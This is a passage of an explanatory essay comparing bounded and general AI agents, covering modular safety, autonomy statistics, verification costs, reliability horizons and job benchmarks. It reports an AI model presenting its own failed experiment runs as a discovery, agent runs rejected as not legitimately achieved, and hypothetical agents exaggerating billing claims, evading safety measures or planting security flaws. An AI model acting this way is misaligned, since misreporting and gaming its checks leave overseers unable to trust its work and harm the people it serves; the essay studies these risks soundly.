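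It can also be hard to tell which data are private and which are untrusted. An inbox is both, since anyone can send an email to it. The patient's file used by the clinic's one-form agent is private too, and it may contain documents from outside the clinic. The form goes to the insurer, so this agent has all three ingredients. To separate them, one component could extract a few facts from the file, such as a diagnosis code and a date, and a second could fill in the form using only those facts. A verifier could then reject anything that isn't a valid code or date. This would work well for the routine parts of the form but badly for a box where the doctor has to explain the case in full.

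### What becomes easier to verify, and who is accountable

Nobody can test a general model on everything it might do. Hyland and colleagues expect a bounded component to be easier to verify because it has far fewer permitted inputs and outputs. They describe its job as a contract under which any input from a class *X* must produce an output in a class *Y*. A verifier only has to judge, for example, whether a document supports a claim or a program passes its tests, rather than whether an entire AI system is trustworthy.

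However, a system can be unsafe even if every component keeps its contract. In symbols, if P₁ to Pₙ are the contracts and G is the safety of the whole system, then in general

P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G.

Suppose one component of the clinic's system is allowed to reveal when a patient has an appointment, and another is allowed to reveal which department uses which room at what time. Neither reveals a diagnosis, but anyone who combines their answers could learn that the patient is seeing a cancer specialist.

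Hyland and colleagues say that researchers need theorems showing when a system made of safe parts is itself safe, and that without them modularity is a useful rule of thumb, not a guarantee. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) gives experimental evidence of the problem. The approval rate of a system built on a small Llama model varied by up to 59 percentage points when only the order of the agents changed.

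The case for better accountability is simpler. If the clinic submits a false claim, it can use a log to find which component proposed the diagnosis code, which one checked it and which one sent the form. The clinic can then replace the faulty component or remove its permissions without shutting down the rest. Hyland and colleagues think certification and legal liability could also be divided by role, so that the supplier of a verifier would be liable for what the verifier approved. They have not yet worked out who should be accountable for harm that comes from an interaction between components that each did their job correctly.

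They also suggest that specialised systems could reduce the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, because its heaviest obligations apply to broad, general-purpose models. This would probably help only when the components run on specialised models.

### What it costs, and how much it could do

Hyland and colleagues concede that bounding agents means "reduced general capability per unit of compute". They consider this loss well worth accepting, but don't estimate how large it is. Part of it comes from coordination. A single agent can keep a whole project in its working memory, while several agents have to send each other messages, read the same background material and wait for checks. On the other hand, a small specialist can do a simple job with less compute than a huge general model. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

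*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* reaches a more moderate conclusion than its title suggests. It recommends a single general system where each step depends closely on the one before, and a group of bounded agents where the work divides well or where privacy and verification matter most. It accepts that open-ended research and complex strategy may be hard to divide, that a powerful orchestrator could turn the group back into a general agent, and that harmless abilities may recombine into harmful ones. It doesn't estimate what share of useful work is left for bounded agents. It describes the most important open problem as working out when a group outperforms a single system on the same budget.

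Because the paper presents no experiments of its own, much of its case that bounded agents could do a lot together rests on analogies with companies, scientific communities and living bodies. The analogy with companies is weaker than it looks. A company's accountant has a narrow job but broader abilities, and can notice that an invoice makes no sense, call the supplier and explain the problem to a colleague. The success of companies therefore doesn't show that workers with narrow abilities could also achieve a great deal together. Cells are a better example of simple parts that form a capable whole, although their arrangement took a very long time to evolve and wasn't designed to be easy to inspect.

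### Bounded AI as an alternative to the race for general AI

Another proposal limits what a system is able to do, as well as what it is allowed to do. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a forum post written at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, Mateusz starts from the pessimistic assumption that the world will neither slow AI development nor learn in time how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe. He asks whether people could then get most of the benefits from systems that never become powerful enough to need that kind of safety solution.

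The post attributes the central danger to effects on the world that have no known upper limit and that nobody can interrupt. A Bounded AI could still have large effects, but only within a chosen field, and it would obey further constraints inside that field. Its abilities would have to be in a "Goldilocks Zone", high enough to deliver much of the value of superintelligence but too low to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz conjectures that this zone exists. If developers aren't sure that a system is below the zone's upper limit, they should also ensure that people can stop it before any damage becomes unacceptable.

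For each system, developers would estimate how large its effects could be inside and outside its field, and how easily people could interrupt the effects in each place. This takes a good understanding of the field, so the post rules out using Bounded AI to automate AI safety research as a whole. Bounded AI might still do parts of that research that people can check.

Four examples show what such systems would need to do and what developers would have to keep them from doing.

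| System | Needs to be able to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant | Read research papers, search for possible drugs and test them on cells | Persuade people, or copy itself to another computer |
| Computer assistant | Do routine jobs such as tidying folders and fixing small faults | Get around safety measures, or communicate freely over the internet |
| Programming agent | Write and test software | Improve itself, or deliberately plant security flaws |
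| Surgical planner | Produce plans for a surgical robot that people can understand | Understand its simulated patient well enough to exploit errors in the simulation |

The laboratory assistant is the most convincing of the four, because finding drugs doesn't require much knowledge of politics or psychology. A person or a simple automated system would also assess each experiment for safety before it began. The programming agent is much less convincing, because it can't do its job without knowing about security flaws. Developers would have to rely on tests and formal proofs of the software instead.

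As evidence that a system can have some abilities without others, Mateusz points to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses no threat of taking over. Similarly, people with dyslexia or dyscalculia have difficulty in one area while their general intelligence is unaffected. The post also notes that OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses. That example is the weakest, because o1 is an old model and its failure was an accident, while a developer who wants to keep a system below a safety limit needs a lasting gap in its abilities. Mateusz did not know how long the existing gaps would last, and suggested that developers might have to create gaps deliberately.

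The hope is partly political. If Bounded AI turned out to be safe and nearly as profitable, companies and governments might stop treating the race to general AI as inevitable, because building something else is easier to accept than building nothing.

One commenter asked how the idea differed from work on corrigibility, which tries to make AI systems accept correction from people. Mateusz answered that bounded systems would not be powerful enough to need full corrigibility. The commenter also doubted that developers could build such systems. With current knowledge, it seems hard to build an AI that reasons very well in one field but can't reason about general problems, such as how to take power. AlphaFold doesn't settle this, because predicting a protein's shape takes much less general reasoning than planning a research programme.

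The same commenter thought that Bounded AI would not stop others from building stronger systems. Convincing the leading companies wouldn't be enough, because many other groups would eventually be able to build powerful and unsafe AI, and one of them would. The commenter therefore saw bounded systems mainly as a means to a "pivotal act", a single decisive step to prevent this. Mateusz replied that people's willingness to take risks depends partly on what AI is already available, so good bounded systems might make the dangerous kind less tempting. That would depend on how much more a general agent could offer.

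## The view that general agents are worth more and will displace bounded ones

Bounded agents can make general ones less tempting only if they are nearly as useful. Many people doubt that they can be, because they think freedom to act makes an AI system better at its work. In their view, every limit makes the system less useful, and companies that don't limit their systems will take customers from those that do.

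### What a system gains by acting

The first full statement of this view was *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen. Branwen uses "Tool AI" more narrowly than Aguirre does, to mean a system that works out what to do but leaves people to do it. Google Maps, for instance, compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

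Branwen argues that an agent can always match a tool:

1. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions.
2. So where acting doesn't help, the agent can do as well as the tool.
3. Where acting does help, the agent can do better.

The same reasoning applies to any limit on an agent. If a general agent can choose from a set of actions G, and a bounded agent from a smaller set B inside it, then

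best result from B ≤ best result from G.

But this is true of every limit, including those that barely reduce an agent's value, so it doesn't show that general agents are worth much more. The argument also compares the best choices open to each agent, and real agents make mistakes. Branwen accepts that an agent needs enough data to learn when not to act.

Branwen's other argument is more informative because it explains where the extra value comes from. A system that can act can also choose how to learn. For example, a program trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat needs more photos of cats, and it will improve faster if it can request them.

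A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material melts. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need about 1,000 tests to find the answer to within a degree. If it chooses each temperature based on the results so far, it can halve the remaining range every time, and ten tests are enough. Branwen cites a general result that, for simple problems of this kind, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows with 1/ε if they are random, but only with log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them.

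Go programs gained even more from acting. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning what worked. Chai and Railton make a similar point in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026) about its successor, AlphaZero, which played better as its developers removed human input. They describe every action as a kind of experiment, since the result may contradict what the agent expected. They also think that what makes agents valuable also makes them risky. A driverless taxi is useful because the passenger doesn't have to specify each turn, which also means that nobody has approved each turn.

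These arguments are strong against systems that can't act at all but weaker against bounded agents, because most of the choices on Branwen's list, such as what to look at, how long to think and which example to study next, don't require much power over the outside world. AlphaZero itself was a narrow agent that could only play board games. Limits should be a bigger disadvantage when an agent can learn only from the real world, because it can't discover, for example, which appeals persuade an insurer without sending some.

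Recent tests fit this pattern but are only suggestive. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of scientific research skills, AI systems that searched more were more accurate. GPT-5.1-search made fewer than two searches per question and did badly, while "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly, did best. The systems differed in other ways too, so searching may not explain the whole gap. *EverydayBench* (2026) held the model constant and changed what it could do. OpenAI's agent Codex passed 32% of 25 everyday computer tasks, whether it could only search the web or could also operate websites by clicking and typing. Freedom to choose what to read may provide much of the benefit on research-like tasks, though 25 tasks are too few to settle this. An agent that can only search can't finish tasks that require changing something, such as booking an appointment.

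### If less agency takes more computing power

A system with limited agency might also be less safe than it looks. One commenter on the paper by Bengio and colleagues worried that a less agentic system would need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power could bring back some of the agency.

With invented numbers, suppose a design produces half as much agency per unit of computing power but needs three times as much power to match a rival. If agency grows in proportion to computing power, the supposedly safer system ends up with

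0.5 × 3 = 1.5

times as much agency as the rival. Nobody knows the real numbers, or whether the relationship is anything like proportional. The commenter thought that experiments might be necessary to find out.

A less efficient way to get the same ability isn't automatically safer. The commenter gave the example of setting a neural network's internal values at random, over and over, until one version happened to perform well. This would use far more computing power than ordinary training, but few people would consider the result safer.

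The objection applies only if the less agentic system has to reach a particular level of ability. An agent that fills in a clinic's forms doesn't need to match a general agent at anything else, so it may need less computing power, not more. But a company whose rivals sell general agents may feel it has to match them, which would make the objection more serious.

### Why competition might loosen limits

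Branwen points out that people usually want results rather than advice, as a traveller wants to arrive rather than be given directions. Waiting for a person also slows a process by a larger factor as AI gets faster. Suppose a clinic takes an hour to prepare an insurance appeal, with 30 minutes for drafting and 30 for a member of staff to check it. An AI system that drafts instantly can only double the clinic's speed. In general, if people account for a share *h* of the time, automating everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Once drafting takes one minute, the check takes up 30 of the remaining 31, and a clinic that drops it can work 31 times as fast as one that keeps it.

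People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people still added a great deal by choosing among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI working alone did better than people and AI together. They also describe a model of who should make the final decision when several people or machines work in sequence. For each one, it uses the ratio

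chance of correcting an existing error ÷ chance of introducing a new one,

and the one with the highest ratio should go last. At present that is likely to be a person, but Hadfield and Koh see no reason why it must stay that way.

Branwen concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the spread of agents, but expects that "the pressure will always be there".

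This pressure affects some limits more than others. Having a person approve each step is slow, whereas software can almost instantly block an agent from opening the wrong file. If Branwen is right, companies will probably give up step-by-step approval and short runs first, and will have less reason to remove permission limits that don't interfere with the work.

### How much freedom people give agents

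The best evidence on this comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude to analyse how people work with the company's agents. The study could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. It also covered 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, but could only examine these individually.

The median Claude Code turn, from when Claude starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed as well as better models.

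New users let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems. Some of the difference may also exist because people who never trusted the agent gave up before reaching 750 sessions.

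For the customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where supervision might seem more important. Still, 80% of calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement.

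Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This partly counts against the argument from competition, which suggests that users would give models all the autonomy they can handle.

Outside researchers found that users pushed back more often. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with programming agents, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after 50.2% of prompts. They had reason to be careful, because when people left all the coding to the agent, it introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, about four times the rate in code people wrote themselves.

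Newer figures from the companies suggest that people are delegating more work but still deciding most of what gets done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made around 80% of the decisions about how to do it and took about ten actions per prompt. The study left out agents that run without a person present, a substantial share of use, so it probably understates agents' overall autonomy.

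*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of Codex, including by OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limits. On June 11, 2026, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, which is possible because one person can run several agents at once, and it had grown by nearly 88% since early April. In the week before June 11, nearly 29% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point, while about two-thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time. Requests also became larger everywhere. Among individual users, the share who asked for at least one job worth more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in under six months.

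The way OpenAI's staff use agents may be an early sign of what others will do once agents are cheap and familiar, or it may be unusual. The Next Web noted that the paper doesn't address whether the company encourages its employees to use Codex, and that time spent on testing and checking may offset some of the gains in speed.

None of these studies compares companies that restrict their agents with rivals that don't, so they can't show that competition is the cause. They do show that limits on run length and requirements for step-by-step approval are loosening, as Branwen's argument would suggest. The evidence on permissions looks different. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what would make them give an agent more autonomy. The most common answer was reliability, but in 59% of responses developers asked for an agent that was bounded, easy to observe or easy to reverse.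 One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access or delete, without supervising every action. Good permission limits make longer runs acceptable to people like this, so competition might strengthen those limits while weakening limits on run length.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest agent teams of 2026 combined long runs with tight limits. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The question was whether the equations that describe the flow of fluids can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, proved that they can:

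1. OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
2. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in around 50 hours.
3. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new result.
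4. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on to the others.
5. About 88 hours after the first agents started, one group had a proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

| Limit | Navier–Stokes agents | The clinic's billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run length | 88 hours, with some redirection by people | Months, with no fixed end |
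| Task | One mathematical problem | Run all billing |
| Permissions | Read a stored copy of the internet, run code, message other agents in the group | Records, messages, claims, payments |
| Knowledge | Whatever the model had learned | Whatever the model had learned |

Supporters of general agents can point out that nobody had to divide the problem into small jobs. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and worked out the mathematics largely by themselves. They ran on a general model rather than one specialized in mathematics. If OpenAI had stopped them every few minutes for approval, they could hardly have finished in four days.

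The episode also shows how quickly competition can push a company to use agents on a very large scale. OpenAI began on September 1, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. It had started training the model only four days earlier, and gave the agents a newer version while they were working. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

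But supporters of bounded agents can point to how restricted these agents were. They had one task with a definite end, and OpenAI kept them isolated and monitored throughout. They couldn't spend money or contact strangers, and there is no sign that they needed to. They reached one of the most valuable results in mathematics with fewer permissions than an agent needs to book a flight. As with AlphaZero, freedom to explore ideas mattered far more than being able to affect the outside world.

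The result was also unusually easy to trust, because people can rely on a proof in Lean without following the agents' reasoning or knowing what they were trying to achieve. Quanta Magazine explains that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, which is a much smaller job. The clinic has no such check for its billing agent, since no program can confirm that a letter to an insurer was honest or that the agent didn't mislead a patient. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore good evidence that long runs can be worthwhile inside tight permissions, but weak evidence that a general agent would be safe or profitable in work that is harder to check.

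### If checking is the scarce resource

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory around verification. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computers improve, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. Agents can therefore produce more and more work that is too expensive to check, and the value people get from it depends on how much they can verify. This would also explain why chatbots and image generators caught on first, since a person can judge a short answer or a picture in seconds.

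Catalini and colleagues don't discuss bounded agents, but their theory suggests a reason to prefer them. Suppose an agent finishes *q* cases an hour, each takes *c* minutes to check, and the clinic uses only checked work. One employee can then deliver

min(*q*, 60/*c*)

cases an hour. With invented numbers, a general agent might finish 100 cases an hour but take a different approach to each, so that checking one takes ten minutes. A bounded agent might finish only 40, always in the same format, and take two minutes to check. The employee can deliver 6 cases an hour with the general agent and 30 with the bounded one, even though the general agent is two and a half times as fast.

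The weak point is the assumption that the clinic uses only checked work. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect many companies to skip the checks, because the company keeps the profit while other people bear much of the risk. If the billing agent exaggerates how ill patients are, the clinic gets paid sooner, and the insurer and the patients may not find out for years. The market would then reward the faster agent, as Branwen expects. The paper proposes making companies liable for the harm their agents cause, so that unchecked work is no longer cheap. It also warns against relying on AI to check AI, since both may miss the same mistakes.

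A general agent's work can also be easy to check. The Navier–Stokes proof was, although a general model produced it, and a general agent that fills in the clinic's standard form gives staff no more to read than a specialist would. A bounded agent has an advantage when its limits reduce what people need to check. If it can open only one patient's file and can't make payments, nobody has to find out whether it looked at other files or search the accounts for a payment it shouldn't have made. With a general agent, the clinic would have to check both the form and everything else the agent might have done while producing it.

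## How much useful work consists of short, specific tasks

Bounded agents are easy to check, but this helps only if there is enough work for them to do. If most valuable work comes in small, separate pieces, agents like the clinic's form-filler could take over a large share of it. But if the value lies mainly in long projects, where each decision depends on earlier ones, bounded agents will do the routine parts, and people or general agents will do the rest.

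### The agents companies already use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that companies had already put to work. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main results come from the interviews and from the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or on trial. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies. For example, 60 people answered the question about how long their agents work alone.

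In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Ten steps can still cover a lot of work if one of them runs a long program. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it used a sandbox and automatic tests of the agent's output.

One team's agent, which does almost the same job as the clinic's, helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each step, but it can't change the order or take on other tasks.

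About 80% of respondents built their agents to increase productivity, and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spend on a task. Only 12% wanted to reduce risk. Two-thirds of the systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, because people can do other things while they wait. The teams reported that an agent that takes minutes is still about ten times faster than a person.

Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with ordinary software or human workers doing the same work, and 83% of those preferred the agent. This is decent evidence that tightly limited agents are worth having, although most respondents made no such comparison and people who build agents are likely to favour them. It is not evidence that limited agents are better than freer ones, because respondents weren't comparing the two.

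### Why the teams limit autonomy

Teams limit the number of steps their agents take mainly for the sake of reliability. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of respondents ranked reliability and related technical problems as their top development priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. In interviews, teams said they limit steps because the problems are complex, an agent may plan the same task differently each time, and long runs are slow.

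They also find it hard to tell whether an agent has done well. Programmers can test new code within minutes, but the insurance team may learn about a mistake only when it costs money or delays a patient's approval. As a result, 74% of respondents rely on people to check the agent's work, and about half also use another AI model as a judge. Every interviewed team that used an AI judge had people review some of its decisions.

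Many teams limit permissions as well. One agent investigates faults in a company's systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change anything. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Agents that deal with customers tend to have the tightest limits, such as a fixed list of actions and required approval at important steps.

Few of these agents are narrow in the strict sense. Seventeen of the 20 teams used commercial models such as Claude and GPT, and 14 used models with no extra training for the job. Companies therefore limit what a general model does and can access without restricting what it knows.

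Whether these limits last depends on why teams set them. A team that stops its agent every ten steps because the model makes mistakes can let it run longer as models improve. Anthropic and OpenAI have since recorded longer runs, which suggests that some teams are doing this. Better models help less if a team limits its agent because it can't tell good work from bad. Pan and colleagues think human checks may remain as a deliberate design choice.

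Their sample is far from representative. Most of the teams they interviewed are in the Americas, with a few in Europe. The researchers recruited interviewees first through their own professional contacts, and advertised the survey at events about agents and on social media. Some companies don't let their staff take part in such studies. The teams were also using models from 2025, which developers have since replaced several times.

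A bigger problem is that the survey measures what companies deploy, not what would be most valuable. A company has little reason to give an agent a three-month project if it expects the agent to fail, however valuable the project is. The lack of long-running agents in 2025 may therefore reflect what models could do at the time more than what companies wanted.

According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, the freelance marketplace Upwork says that two decades of job postings break down into roughly 500 to 1,000 recurring tasks, which can be recombined into any assignment. If that is right, a library of 1,000 bounded agents could contribute to almost every job on the site. Upwork has a commercial interest in this claim because it intends to sell work in pieces. The number of tasks also doesn't show how hard it is to combine them. Somebody still has to work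 out which tasks a client needs and notice when the finished pieces don't fit together.

### How reliability shortens the task

An agent may be able to attempt a long task without being reliable enough to do it unsupervised. A measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, helps to distinguish between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete at a given success rate. The length is the time a human expert would need, and the agent may take much more or less. So a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert ten hours. METR bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks.

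The published figures lag well behind the newest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, the latest model with a full set of figures was Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its method in early March 2026. METR estimates that horizons have doubled roughly every 129 days since 2023. If that pace continued after the correction, the best models would have reached around 50 hours by December, but nobody has measured this.

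The measurements are also least trustworthy for long tasks. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes, because the agent had not achieved the result legitimately.

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. To see how much shorter the tasks must be for better reliability, suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, halving over each further stretch of the same length. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

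2^(−*t*/*T*).

Turned round, the longest task the agent can do with a success rate of *p* is

*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*p*).

For *p* = 99%, the logarithm is about 0.0145, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

| Success rate needed | Longest task, if the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
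| 95% | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

Even with a horizon of 50 hours, an agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 43 minutes. This is a strong reason to keep tasks short where mistakes have serious consequences, but it matters less where they do little harm. Someone who wants ideas for a new drug may be happy with an agent that fails nine times out of ten, as long as the good idea is easy to recognise.

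Difficulty tends to be concentrated in a few places, so the model's assumption that the risk of failure is the same throughout every task is often wrong. Suppose an agent has all the skills it needs for nine jobs in ten but lacks an essential one for the tenth. It will succeed 90% of the time however long the jobs take, so shortening them won't help.

Agents can also find and correct their own mistakes. A programming agent whose code fails a test can try again, so an early error need not ruin the project, and long tasks may go better than the formula predicts. They go worse than it predicts when an agent loses track of what it is doing or builds on a mistake it hasn't noticed. This may have happened to the health-care agents that did much worse when they worked through all their tasks in one session.

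The model implies that an AI system's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, however capable the system is. Metavert reports that METR has found a roughly constant ratio between the two, which is consistent with the model. Other models would also produce a constant ratio, though, so the nine-minute figure is best treated as a rough guide to how quickly reliability declines.

### Tests on whole jobs

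METR's tasks come with clear goals, unlike most real jobs. The research group Epoch AI has tried to get closer to real work by giving models tasks from its own office. In tests published in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task, with no help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

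The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work, because the 65% may include the easiest requirements and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. The models were better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one case, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about those models.

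Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

But Epoch had already removed one task from the tests because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates this step. The first job that AI took over was short and specific, and a person can check the result at a glance. When the designers made a less definite request, for a whole graphic in Epoch's style, the same model included far too much information.

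Epoch is one small organisation that does unusual work. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

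That rate has risen quickly. The best system achieved 2.5% when the index began in October 2025, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). In July 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the current rate may well be higher.

The index is a harsh test because it scores a nearly finished project the same as one the agent never started. According to a commenter on Epoch's October post, 45.6% of the failures in the first results were work below a professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or badly formed files. A freelancer might have been able to fix some of that work in an hour. The index therefore measures how often an agent can replace a person, so it may greatly understate how often an agent can help one.

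OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on individual tasks instead of whole projects. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that the best models at the time were approaching experts in the quality of their work. The newest models are harder to compare with experts, because OpenAI has not published a GDPval result for every release. The news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave none for GPT-6 Astra.

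In the autumn of 2025, AI was close to professional standard on single tasks but could complete only about one freelance project in 40. Part of the reason is probably that AI can do parts of a project but not a whole one. The tests also cover different kinds of work, and the freelance projects include a lot of 3D design and video, which don't resemble ordinary office work.

Even the freelance projects are more clearly defined than most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that a high score would not mean AI could do a whole profession's work from start to finish, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In a real job, someone first has to turn a vague request into a task like the ones in the tests.

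### What frequent checking costs

If an agent isn't reliable enough to finish a job alone, a person can check its work along the way. How much of the value is left depends on how often. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an eight-hour job is worth $800, that checking costs $100 an hour, and that the agent costs almost nothing to run. With *n* checks of *m* minutes each, the amount left is

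$800 − $100 × (*n* × *m* ÷ 60).

| Checks | Total checking time | Cost of checking | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-minute check at the end | 30 minutes | $50 | $750 |
| Eight 10-minute checks, one an hour | 80 minutes | $133 | $667 |
| 48 five-minute checks, one every ten minutes | 4 hours | $400 | $400 |

A five-minute check after every ten minutes' worth of work uses up half the value of the job. An agent that could work for an hour between checks would be worth much more to its owner, even if it were no better at anything else.

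The table leaves out some drawbacks of stopping often. Each time, the person has to remember what the job was about, and the agent may lose information if it starts afresh. The job also has to wait until someone is available. If the wait averages 20 minutes, eight checks add almost three hours to the job, and 48 checks add 16. Waiting is tolerable when the work can run overnight, as it can for many of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, but not when a customer is on the phone.

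The table also leaves out the main benefit, which is catching errors early. Suppose the agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and fails at a constant rate. It will complete the eight-hour job correctly about 57% of the time. If there is only one check, at the end, and no time to start again, the expected value is

0.574 × $800 − $50 ≈ $409.

With hourly checks, the agent has to redo only the hour that went wrong. Each hour's work is sound about 93% of the time, so the job needs 8.6 checks on average, and the expected value is about $657. But if there is time to repeat the whole job until it passes, the single final check is best again, at about $713, because the agent's time is so cheap. (All of this assumes that the checks never miss a mistake.)

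It is therefore often better to check an agent just before it does something permanent, such as sending a form to an insurer, than to check it at regular intervals. The agent can then work freely on anything it can redo. This approach could require fairly few checks if permanent actions are as rare as they appeared to be among the agents that Anthropic's customers had built.

### Work that bounded agents do well, and work they miss

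Bounded agents are best suited to work that comes up often, arrives with all the necessary information, and produces something people can check quickly. Epoch's basic charts fit this description, and so do large parts of the paperwork for insurance approvals. Frequency matters because setting up an agent can take a lot of work. The insurance team in the study by Pan and colleagues needed months to collect and label the data for testing its agent. That effort makes sense for thousands of requests, but not for a job that comes up twice a year.

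Narrow agents are less suited to work in which the most important problem is one that nobody has assigned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on 50 simulated tax cases, includes an example. (Surge AI sells data for training models, so it has some interest in showing what they can't do yet.) A client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax purposes. The agent correctly found that on either date she would qualify for a tax break that can exempt up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because the owner must have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. A long enough delay in the sale could therefore cost her a lot of money.

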